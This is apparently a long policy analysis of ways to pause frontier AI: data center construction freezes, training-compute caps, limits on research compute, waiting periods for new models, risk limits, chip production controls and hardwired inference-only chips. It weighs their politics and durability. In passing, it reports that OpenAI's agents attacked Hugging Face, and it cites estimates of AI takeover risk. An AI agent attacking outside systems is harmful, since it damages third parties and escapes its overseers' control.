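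Competition with China is likely to divide voters most. Labow reports that the parties agree that keeping AI under human control is important but differ more over competition with other countries. According to Krueger, most Americans would support a unilateral pause by American companies despite Chinese competition. This is better evidence that voters are committed to a pause than answers to a question that doesn't mention China, but the answers from MAGA supporters in the same poll suggest that a Republican politician might be far from having such a majority.

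Many voters probably don't hold these opinions strongly. Only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in the September survey that Boudreau describes. That was more than twice the share in December, but far behind the cost of living and jobs. A voter can sincerely support pausing AI and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

Pollsters could compare support for the two policies in a randomized experiment. They would describe the same two-year pause to half of the respondents as a construction freeze and to the other half as a cap on training compute. Within each half, some would hear nothing about drawbacks, and others would hear about more expensive cloud computing, slower medical progress or a Chinese lead in AI. If hearing the drawbacks reduced support for the cap less than support for the freeze, the cap's backers would have a reason to bring it to voters, even though it is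 defined in a unit few voters know.

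## Would either restriction survive after it became law?

A construction freeze would probably remain law longer than a training-compute cap, but with a growing list of exceptions. Many people would notice if Congress repealed a freeze, so its opponents would do better to seek exemptions for particular projects. A cap would have fewer committed defenders, and a regulator could undo most of it by raising the compute limit. Either would first have to get past President Trump, who opposes both data center freezes and new restrictions on AI companies.

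### How one paper mill sank Maine's freeze

Nearly every Democrat in Maine's legislature supported LD 307, the bill to stop permits for large data centers until November 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). In mid-April 2026, observers still expected Gov. Janet Mills, also a Democrat, to sign the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), but she vetoed it on April 24.

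In her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, Governor Janet Mills wrote that she supported a temporary freeze and would have signed this one if it had exempted a $550 million data center at a former paper mill in Jay. The mill closed in 2023, when it made up an estimated 22% of the town's tax base, and earlier attempts to redevelop it had failed. The new project already had several permits. Mills expected it to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and to avoid much of the harm that worried legislators by reusing the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had written to her in support.

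Seth Berry, who runs the advocacy group Our Power, called the concern about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse", according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). But Mills was running for the US Senate at the time and trailing in the Democratic primary, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. Vetoing a bill that almost all Democratic legislators wanted was unlikely to help her in that primary, so her stated reasons were probably the real ones.

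The bill's supporters didn't have the two-thirds majority they needed to override the veto, so the freeze didn't become law. Mills then set up a council to study data centers, which LD 307 would also have done, and signed a separate law that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives.

Legislators could have had a freeze with one exception. They had a decent reason to refuse the exception, since other towns with a closed mill could have asked for one too. But Maine has only nine data centers. Congress would hear from far more towns like Jay, and each would have a House member to argue its case.

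### Who would ask for exceptions?

Construction unions would be among the first to oppose a freeze. Matthew Aracich, who leads a council of building trades unions on Long Island, argued against New York's within days of its signing. He wrote in *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums* (Aracich, 2026) that it ignored the state's existing safeguards and put Long Island at a disadvantage. Thibault (2026) reported in *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first* that contractors objected on the day Gov. Kathy Hochul signed the order.

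Other unions are less enthusiastic about data centers, because AI may replace their members. Unions are split over the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill now in Congress that would shorten environmental reviews and let developers build data centers on public land. The building trades strongly support it, while unions of dockworkers, flight attendants and nurses oppose it, according to Johnson (2026) in *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA*. In Nevada, too, some unions want more data centers and others want a moratorium, as Reynolds (2026) reported in *Some Nevada unions love data centers*.

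Sanders's bill tries to bridge this gap by requiring that data centers built after the freeze create union jobs. That would do little for an electrician who would be out of work during the freeze. Utilities also have a reason to want exceptions, because they usually earn a regulated return on the power lines and plants they build, and data centers need a lot of both.

Landowners and developers can challenge construction restrictions in court. On November 3, about 80% of voters in Trenton, Ohio, approved a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts. Nine days later, the real estate company Prologis sued the city, as Giella (2026) reported in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*. Prologis had worked for more than a year on a 250-megawatt project there, and it argues that its permits and spending give it a right to finish. In Georgia, a landowner is suing DeKalb County for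 $30 million. It claims that officials promised it could build a data center and then declared a freeze, according to WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026).

Such claims don't always succeed. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one developer's suit, partly because the company was inconsistent about what property right it had lost, but left it free to sue again, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. A freeze can also end without a trial. In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney declared a 12-month freeze invalid less than two months after the county board approved it, according to Olsen (2026), *Data center moratorium declared invalid*. The board could then consider a $5 billion project that the freeze's supporters had hoped to stop. The federal bill would probably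 attract larger claims than any of these, because it would halt half-built data centers even if their owners held every permit.

A freeze could block hundreds of ordinary projects and still fail to pause frontier training if it made exceptions for a handful of sites as large as the Trenton project. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a site that size could hold about 167,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 17 days.

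The freeze's supporters live near the sites and vote, which is their one great advantage. After the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, few politicians would want to campaign for full repeal, but an exemption for a site such as a closed paper mill would be much easier to defend.

### How Singapore and Dublin reopened

Two freezes abroad lasted several years and ended in similar ways. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because it was short of land and electricity. In January 2022 it announced that it would resume approvals, but only for selected projects. More than 20 applicants competed, and in July 2023 the government chose four, totaling about 80 megawatts. The four had to meet strict energy-efficiency standards.

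Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. Several years earlier, the grid operator had stopped offering most data centers new connections around Dublin, a policy it expected to last until 2028. In December 2025, the energy regulator replaced that policy with conditions. A new data center must provide generators or batteries that can match its demand, and after a transition period it must get at least 80% of its electricity from additional renewable sources in Ireland.

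These cases are encouraging for anyone who wants a freeze to last two or three years. Officials kept both restrictions in place that long, and neither government simply dropped its restriction at the end. But AI safety played no part in either decision, so the cases can't show how long people would support a freeze for that reason.

They do suggest that a freeze that began with complaints about electricity would end with conditions on electricity. That would be a problem for a pause on AI, because the companies training frontier models are among those best able to pay for their own power plants and could be the first to start building again.

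### One number, and few people watching it

No country has enacted a training-compute cap, so the nearest evidence comes from weaker legislation. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill even though it didn't limit how large a model could be.

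Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Critics would make the same objection to a cap, with some justification now that developers train strong models with less computation. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but requires less of companies. He accepted the threshold when crossing it meant publishing a safety plan. Companies would fight a cap much harder because it would make crossing the threshold illegal.

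AI companies could afford to fight a cap after it became law. Meta and OpenAI have each spent tens of millions of dollars on lobbying against AI regulation, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The benefit of a cap would be a disaster that didn't happen, so its supporters would have nothing visible to show voters. Many employees of AI companies have asked for a way to slow down together, so a cap might have some defenders inside the industry. But any company that expected to win the race after the cap ended would have a reason to push for an early end.

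Legislators can also postpone a rule before it starts. The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. It left in place the separate duties for developers of the largest general-purpose models, which were already in force. One postponement is limited evidence, but a rule is easier to delay while companies have not yet paid to comply and officials are not ready to enforce it. A cap that waited for new monitoring hardware would be easier to delay for both reasons. A rule that rests only on a president's authority is weaker still. President Trump rescinded Biden's reporting requirements on his first day back in office.

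Raising the limit would attract less attention than any of this. American controls on exports of fast computers are a precedent. For sales to countries such as China and Russia, Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the speed at which the controls began 95-fold between 1999 and 2002, from 2,000 to 190,000 million operations a second. They reported the changes to Congress and had a reasonable argument, since ordinary business computers were starting to exceed the old limits. A similar increase would raise a cap from 10^24 FLOP to almost 10^26, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26.

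The argument for raising the export limit doesn't apply to a training-compute cap, because better algorithms already let developers do more with the same number of FLOPs each year. A fixed cap therefore weakens even if the regulator does nothing. A construction freeze would keep blocking new buildings without further action, although companies could still install faster chips in existing ones if the law allowed upgrades.

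Congress could make a cap harder to weaken by letting the regulator lower the limit but requiring a vote to raise it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes further by requiring both the United States and China to agree to a higher limit. Companies that wanted to exceed the limit would then have to win a public debate over raising it or persuade the regulator to grant more exemptions.

### Would a freeze make AI safety a left-wing cause?

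Some critics of Sanders's freeze share his fears about AI. Nat Purser warned in Asterisk that a freeze led by progressives could "cement AI safety as a 'left' issue" when it needs supporters in both parties. Purser called the bill's conditions a "progressive policy grab bag" and pointed out that when Sanders introduced it, he talked about the environment and electricity costs before AI safety.

Some advocates of a treaty against superintelligence make a stronger version of the argument. They think many of the environmental complaints about data centers are weak, and that opponents will use those complaints to discredit everything associated with them. Anyone who then proposed a limit on training compute would first have to explain that it wasn't another attack on data centers. These advocates would like the bill to make a pause respectable, but they don't want it to pass.

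A reader of Purser's essay replied that coalitions normally form this way. People who worry about jobs or water may listen to a warning about AI from someone who takes their concerns seriously. The reader compared this to the campaign for more housing, which unites developers, young renters and some socialists who disagree about nearly everything else. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that Sanders made a similar point in July, after New York's freeze. He said that the idea was entering the mainstream only months after people had dismissed it as radical.

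Events since then have mostly gone against Purser's fear about the freeze itself. Gov. Greg Abbott of Texas, a strong Trump supporter, reversed his position and urged regulators to stop issuing permits (Leubsdorf, *Trump's adamant AI stance*, 2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for Senate in Michigan, called for a one-year pause there (Bobic, *Trump’s Call to ‘Let Data Reign’ Clashes with Republicans’ Caution*, 2026). Republican Sen. Josh Hawley of Missouri urged his party to act on a moratorium before it lost the Senate majority (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026).

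It is less clear that the freeze has made many of these people more concerned about AI safety. Most Republicans who want a freeze talk about electricity bills and local control. Hawley is an exception. He opened an investigation into OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but he was already critical of AI companies.

The freeze also hasn't obviously harmed cooperation on AI rules. In September, six months after Sanders introduced it, several AI safety bills had sponsors from both parties, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). One would require developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks, another would have the Energy Department test advanced models, and a third would require a "kill switch". None of them had enough support to pass, and none would cap training. The bill that would pause training, the Ban Artificial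 Superintelligence Act, came from leading progressives, so a cap could come to be seen as partisan even without the data center fight.

The think tank IFP fears that disruption from AI could produce a political backlash and "poorly-reasoned policy measures, such as broad bans on new data centers." It wants Congress to prepare narrower responses in advance and ensure that companies can still build data centers in America. If Congress passes no good AI rules, the public might demand a freeze, and companies might then use the freeze's failures to argue against the next set of rules. A freeze adopted in a panic would also be fragile, because legislators would have had little time to consider which exceptions would undermine it.

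### The line-up in Washington

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On November 17, Rep. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, Rep. Chellie Pingree of Maine and two incoming members urged Congress to pass the federal freeze, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026). McGovern is the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the floor. Sen. Elissa Slotkin has since asked for a pause on both data center construction and the most advanced models.

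But the party is divided, and some of the main positions below date from July:

| Position | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Pause both construction and advanced AI | Sens. Sanders and Slotkin |
| Freeze construction nationwide | Reps. Ocasio-Cortez, McGovern and Pingree; Sen. Hawley (R) |
| Regulate data centers first, and freeze construction if that fails | Rep. Frank Pallone |
| Support state or local freezes | Sen. Raphael Warnock; Sen. Roger Marshall (R); Rep. Nancy Mace (R) |
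| Had not endorsed a national freeze by July | The Democratic leaders, Rep. Hakeem Jeffries and Sen. Chuck Schumer |
| Oppose a national freeze | Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Kathy Castor |
| Opposes state freezes and new restrictions on AI companies | President Trump |

Pallone's view may matter most, because he is the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026), he said he would first try for rules on pollution, sites and electricity costs, and turn to a moratorium if those failed. If the freeze is mainly a threat to get such rules, he would have little reason to keep it once he had them, and those rules wouldn't limit AI training.

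Trump has attacked even the milder freezes. A day after Hochul signed New York's order, he demanded that the state reverse it, and he called data centers "LIQUID GOLD" (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*). He also called Abbott's pause in Texas a mistake (Bolt, 2026, *President Trump Weighs in on Texas' Data Center Moratorium*). Roll Call reported that Trump dismissed the AI industry's safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China.

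Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, and both restrictions have far fewer votes than that. Ed Tarnowski, a technology fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects a freeze bill to return in the new Congress but can't say how much support it will get (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). Trump's term runs until January 2029, so unless he changes his mind, supporters may have to wait for the next president.

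Even a veto-proof majority would have to rely on the administration to enforce the law. Sanders's freeze would have the Secretary of Energy inspect data centers. *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground* (Bennett, 2026) reports that the current secretary, Chris Wright, has called New York's pause "backwards". A secretary with that view could send few inspectors and accept whatever owners reported. Neighbors would still notice new buildings under a freeze, but a reluctant official would be harder to catch under a cap, because the public couldn't see training runs that exceeded it.

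According to Popli, Slotkin wants a permanent committee on AI safety with members from both parties and both chambers, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. This might help a cap more than a freeze, because committee members could question a regulator who raised the limit or stopped auditing, which ordinary voters would be unlikely to do. But over the years the atomic energy committee became one of the nuclear industry's strongest supporters, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

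## Could the two be combined, or replaced by something better?

A construction freeze and a training-compute cap could be combined. The cap would stop companies from moving existing chips into giant training runs, which a freeze alone would allow, and the freeze would limit the experiments and AI agents that the cap doesn't cover. But the freeze would still make computing scarcer for the public. A limit on the share of computing that companies use to make AI more capable looks like a better first step, because it slows the same research and leaves more chips for customers.

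### What each adds to the other

If Congress froze construction, developers could still make their training runs several times larger by reassigning chips from serving customers and running experiments. A training-compute cap would block that from the first day.

Now suppose the cap came first and Congress adds a complete freeze that covers upgrades. Companies could no longer run more small experiments each year just by adding chips, and the list of sites to inspect would stop growing. If the cap ended after two years, the largest training runs would jump nine-fold instead of 61-fold, because only algorithms would have improved. This assumes that the freeze doesn't end on the same day and release a stockpile of chips.

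The freeze would matter most under a treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing even when everyone obeys a pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would reach the paused frontier sooner. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, proposes designing an AI pause around how long a country would need to break out of it, as negotiators did for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. That deal limited how far Iran could enrich uranium, much as a cap limits training, and how many centrifuges it could run, as a freeze limits chips.

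**Illustration.** A country with a million H100-equivalents breaks a cap of 10^24 FLOP by starting a run of 10^27. Its chips work at 40% of their rated speed. This is how long it would need to train a model of the same capability:

| When it breaks the cap | Chips have grown 2.6-fold a year | Chips have not grown |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 29 days | 29 days |
| After two years, with no better algorithms | 4 days | 29 days |
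| After two years, with algorithms improving three-fold a year | 11 hours | 3 days |

The freeze gives other countries about seven times as long to react, with or without better algorithms. But three days is hardly enough time to arrange a diplomatic meeting, so a treaty would also need to slow algorithmic research or keep the number of chips well below today's.

The main objection to combining the two is that it would lose the cap's greatest advantage, which is sparing nearly everyone. Hospitals and small developers would again pay more for cloud computing. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can slow down because it has a nine-to-one lead over China in AI computing, and an American freeze without a Chinese one would shrink that lead.

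### Which should come first?

Officials could start a freeze sooner than a cap, because they only have to stop issuing permits, while a cap needs auditors and records of how the chips are used. A freeze could therefore keep the number of large AI sites steady while a regulator prepared to enforce the cap.

That would also suggest a better condition for lifting a freeze than any in the current freezes. An owner could expand a data center once auditors could account for the chips already in it. Companies that wanted to build would then have a reason to help set up the monitoring, which they would presumably prefer to waiting for Congress to pass laws on jobs, product safety and the climate.

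Introducing the two measures one after the other causes a timing problem in either order. A freeze takes two or three years to slow a determined developer much, so a government that started with a freeze alone would gain little at first. If it started with a cap and added a freeze only after the cap failed, the freeze would take effect years too late.

The best compromise is probably to pass both in one law that starts with an inventory of chips. Owners would declare their chips on the first day, so upgrades would be easier to police and auditors would know where to look for training runs. The largest companies would start logging their work at the same time, and the cap would apply to them as soon as auditors could check the logs. As Lifland points out, even a rule that only delays a company's internal use of a new model would need these logs.

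### Dividing up a company's chips

About a week after the employees' letter of July 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested regulating what companies do with their chips. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes several rules that the US government could impose by itself, beginning with a temporary halt. During the halt, companies could use their chips only to serve outside customers and would have to leave any spare ones idle. They couldn't train new models or run experiments, but the public could use at least as much AI as before.

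The halt's great advantage is that it is simple enough to introduce with almost no preparation. But companies could prepare by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could keep looking for ways to run models more efficiently. The AI Futures Project treats the halt as a stopgap until a rule that allows some training is ready.

That rule could set minimum shares, for example 70% of computing for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, this would mean:

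| Use | Share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | At least 70% | 700,000 |
| Published safety research | At least 25% | 250,000 |
| Everything else, including training, experiments and the company's own AI agents | At most 5% | 50,000 |

Safety research can also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that this spillover would equal another 5% of the company's computing, so the company would have the equivalent of 100,000 chips for improving its models. In an example by Dean and Larsen, an unrestricted company uses 64% of its computing to improve its models, which would be 640,000 chips.

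The remaining 50,000 chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, could still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that. The company would have to give up nearly all its other research during the run. So the shares would slow research considerably but wouldn't rule out a dangerous training run, which is a good reason to keep a cap as well.

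A fixed percentage also allows more computing as companies buy chips. If the company's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, its 10% would amount to 676,000 H100-equivalents after two years, slightly more than it used for this work before the rule. A construction freeze would prevent that, but the regulator could achieve much the same effect by lowering the percentage, without making computing scarcer for customers. The AI Futures Project proposes adjusting the percentages according to tests of what the newest models can do, including unreleased ones.

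Companies would look for ways around the shares. For example, a customer could generate training data on a company's chips and sell it back to the company, so companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

The publication rule is meant to spare auditors from deciding what counts as safety research. A company that used its safety share to make models more capable would pay for the work and then have to publish the results, where its competitors could use them. But companies might keep their best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less informative about the models people actually use. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5%, allow companies to keep some code secret, and raise the share if the results were good.

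In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a simpler limit, under which a company could use at most 15% of its computing for work that makes AI more capable, including safety work that does so as a side effect. Our example company could use 150,000 chips for this work. They estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by about a year. They think a year probably isn't enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to negotiate something more lasting.

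This version brings back the problem of classifying research. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish a breakdown of their computing every two weeks, for instance, with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that supposedly don't improve capabilities. An auditor would pick the projects at random, in proportion to the computing they used. If a company had mislabeled a tenth of that computing, the chance that at least one such project would be in the sample is:

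**1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%**

That is reassuring only if someone reading the description can tell what the project was really for.

### Making the newest models wait

Another way to slow automated research is to keep the best AI out of it. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could train a new model and sell it to the public immediately, but its own research agents would have to run on an older one.

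People who disagree about the danger of AI might both accept this rule, because its effect depends on how much AI contributes to AI research. It would burden companies very little if AI contributes little, as some skeptics believe, but would slow the research a great deal if AI is about to take it over. The rule would also give the public several months' experience with a model before that model could help design its successor.

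Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to pass a shorter version. In September, he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law, including a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. Companies would at first have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a federal agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

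The AI Futures Project likes the idea but finds the wait too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's median estimates of the delay from each measure:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait required by law | About 2 months | 3½ to 5 months |
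| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's model predicts that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. Research continues in the meantime, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods.

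The estimates for the legal wait are uncertain, and generous in one respect. They are based on a wait that begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release a series of modest updates and argue that none was significant. Congress would need to define "significantly", perhaps by comparing each model with the best one from several months before.

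In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the voluntary wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, in which case six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks.

A two-week wait is short, but Anthropic can use it to learn how to keep a new model out of research. Auditors would need to know this to enforce any longer wait. They would have to check which model each research agent used and decide what counted as AI research. This is easier than estimating how dangerous a model is, but no outsider could do it from public records.

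### Setting a limit on risk

A government could also regulate the risk directly. In the AI Futures Project's version, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe in the coming month. If the average estimate for a company was above the legal limit, the company would have to slow down or make its work safer. It could keep improving its models if it had good evidence that doing so was safe, whereas a FLOP limit would apply regardless of such evidence.

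The example limit is an average of about 1% a month for each company. That sounds low, but if three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

**1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 42%**

The AI Futures Project gives an example in which assessors put the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if development continues at full speed, and think the United States could reduce it to about 40% while staying ahead of China. The project calls this an enormously high level of risk and is very unsure of the numbers, which are only illustrative.

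In August, the group considered a risk limit the ideal system if the government had time to set it up well. By November 30, one of its researchers was arguing against relying on judgments of risk now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, says that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let companies continue. Westover compares the approach to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may not work as well as expected.

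According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, Amodei had considered limits on research computing in September but now favors blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. A federal agency could stop a training run as well as a release, which Parekh describes as close to a license to train. This approach would reward companies for improving safety, but someone would have to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, a weakness that Westover also describes.

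A training-compute cap is much cruder than either proposal, which is an advantage when nobody can measure the risk. An auditor can show that a company exceeded 10^25 FLOP without first having to convince anyone of what the model might do.

### Fewer chips instead of fewer buildings

Governments that wanted to limit total computing could monitor chip factories instead of construction sites. Koopmanschap and Barten write that they would have to watch only a few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the specialized packaging for AI chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Nobody can currently build a factory for frontier AI chips in secret, because it would be too large and complex.

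Barnett and colleagues list several possible controls. Inspectors could limit how many chips a factory makes, allow only approved designs, or confirm a complete shutdown from satellite images and electricity use. Governments could also restrict the supply of manufacturing equipment.

Limits on chip production would affect AI quickly. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that chip production was already slowing the growth of AI computing that spring, and that new factories take years to build. A limit on AI chips would also spare the air-cooled server halls that New York's order delays. Governments would have to limit AI chips specifically, or their packaging and memory, because closing a whole TSMC factory would also stop it from making chips for phones and laptops.

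Limiting chip production is difficult because other countries would have to agree. Congress can stop construction in Virginia by itself, but it would need help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to control chip factories, and China would try to make more chips of its own. A production limit also wouldn't stop developers from moving existing chips into training, so it could replace a construction freeze but not a training-compute cap.

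### Chips that can't train a model

Krueger also thinks a freeze on new data centers isn't enough. In November 2026, Krueger and a team of 26 researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. As the new chips replaced existing ones, people could keep using AI, but developers would lose the means to train new models. Anyone who stole or smuggled the new chips couldn't train AI with them either.

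Something like the new chips already exists. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from a company called Taalas that have one model's parameters permanently built into the silicon. They produce about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as an ordinary AI chip. The owner can't switch to a better model, which would normally be a serious drawback but would matter less during a pause. However, an owner who discovered a dangerous flaw in the model would have to replace the chip.

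Most chips sold for inference are more flexible, so they can sometimes be adapted for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that engineers have already done this with Amazon's Inferentia chips. Designers would have to deliberately make future chips bad at training, for example by fixing the order of their operations, and developers would work hard to get around those limits. The report estimates that developing suitable chips would take one to four years.

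Replacing the old chips would take longer still. The world's computing power has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, so factories working at last year's pace would need about 19 months to make as much as now exists. Including development time, the whole change would take two and a half to five and a half years, though the new chips might be so fast that owners would need fewer of them. Governments would need to cap or halt training until then, because the old chips would still work.

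Krueger says that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are much less optimistic, and expect investigators to leave perhaps a million of 20.2 million frontier chips, or 5%, unaccounted for. Governments could presumably find more by searching private records and buildings. Even if Krueger is right, the missing 0.1% would be about 20,000 chips. If they performed like H100s, a developer who had all of them could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours, or one of 10^26 FLOP in about five months.

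The new chips could also help with AI research without doing any training. They could run agents that write code and look for better algorithms, or generate data for someone training a model on hidden chips. A hardwired pause would make cheating slow and difficult, but governments would still have to search for old chips and perhaps restrict some research.

### How the alternatives do on the five tests

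| Option | Targeting | Threshold | Observability | Release | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap and freeze together | Good for training, but the freeze also affects other computing | FLOP limit needs regular cuts | Buildings are easy to see, training runs are not | Needs separate conditions for each | Freeze would probably collect exemptions |
| Shares of computing | Good | Loosens as companies add chips | Needs auditors inside companies | Regulator can relax it gradually | Easy to weaken by changing a percentage |
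| Nine-month-old models only | Good if AI does much of the research | Moves forward automatically | Needs auditors inside companies | Could be permanent | Skeptics might accept it |
| Amodei's 60–90 day wait | Same, but weaker | "Significantly greater" is vague | Needs auditors inside companies | Could be permanent | Has some industry support |
| Limit on risk | Best in principle | Depends on assessors' judgment | Poor | Adjusts as AI becomes safer | Vulnerable to pressure on assessors |
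| Limit on chip production | Covers all AI, but little else | Must count computing power, not just chips | Very good | Needs a separate safety condition | Depends on several governments |
| Hardwired pause | Good | Not needed for the new chips | Good for new chips, poor for hidden old ones | Factories must make training chips again | Very good once complete |

The hardwired pause is the most durable option because nobody could end it overnight. If a new president repealed a limit on the share of computing used for research, the company with a million H100-equivalents could go from using 50,000 of them for research to using them all the next morning, a 20-fold increase. A company whose chips could only run approved models would have to wait for factories to make new chips, which would give other governments time to notice and respond.

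Rules that apply only in the United States may not last long enough for that to matter. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. It expects domestic rules to gain about a year, unless China also chooses to slow down, and thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades.
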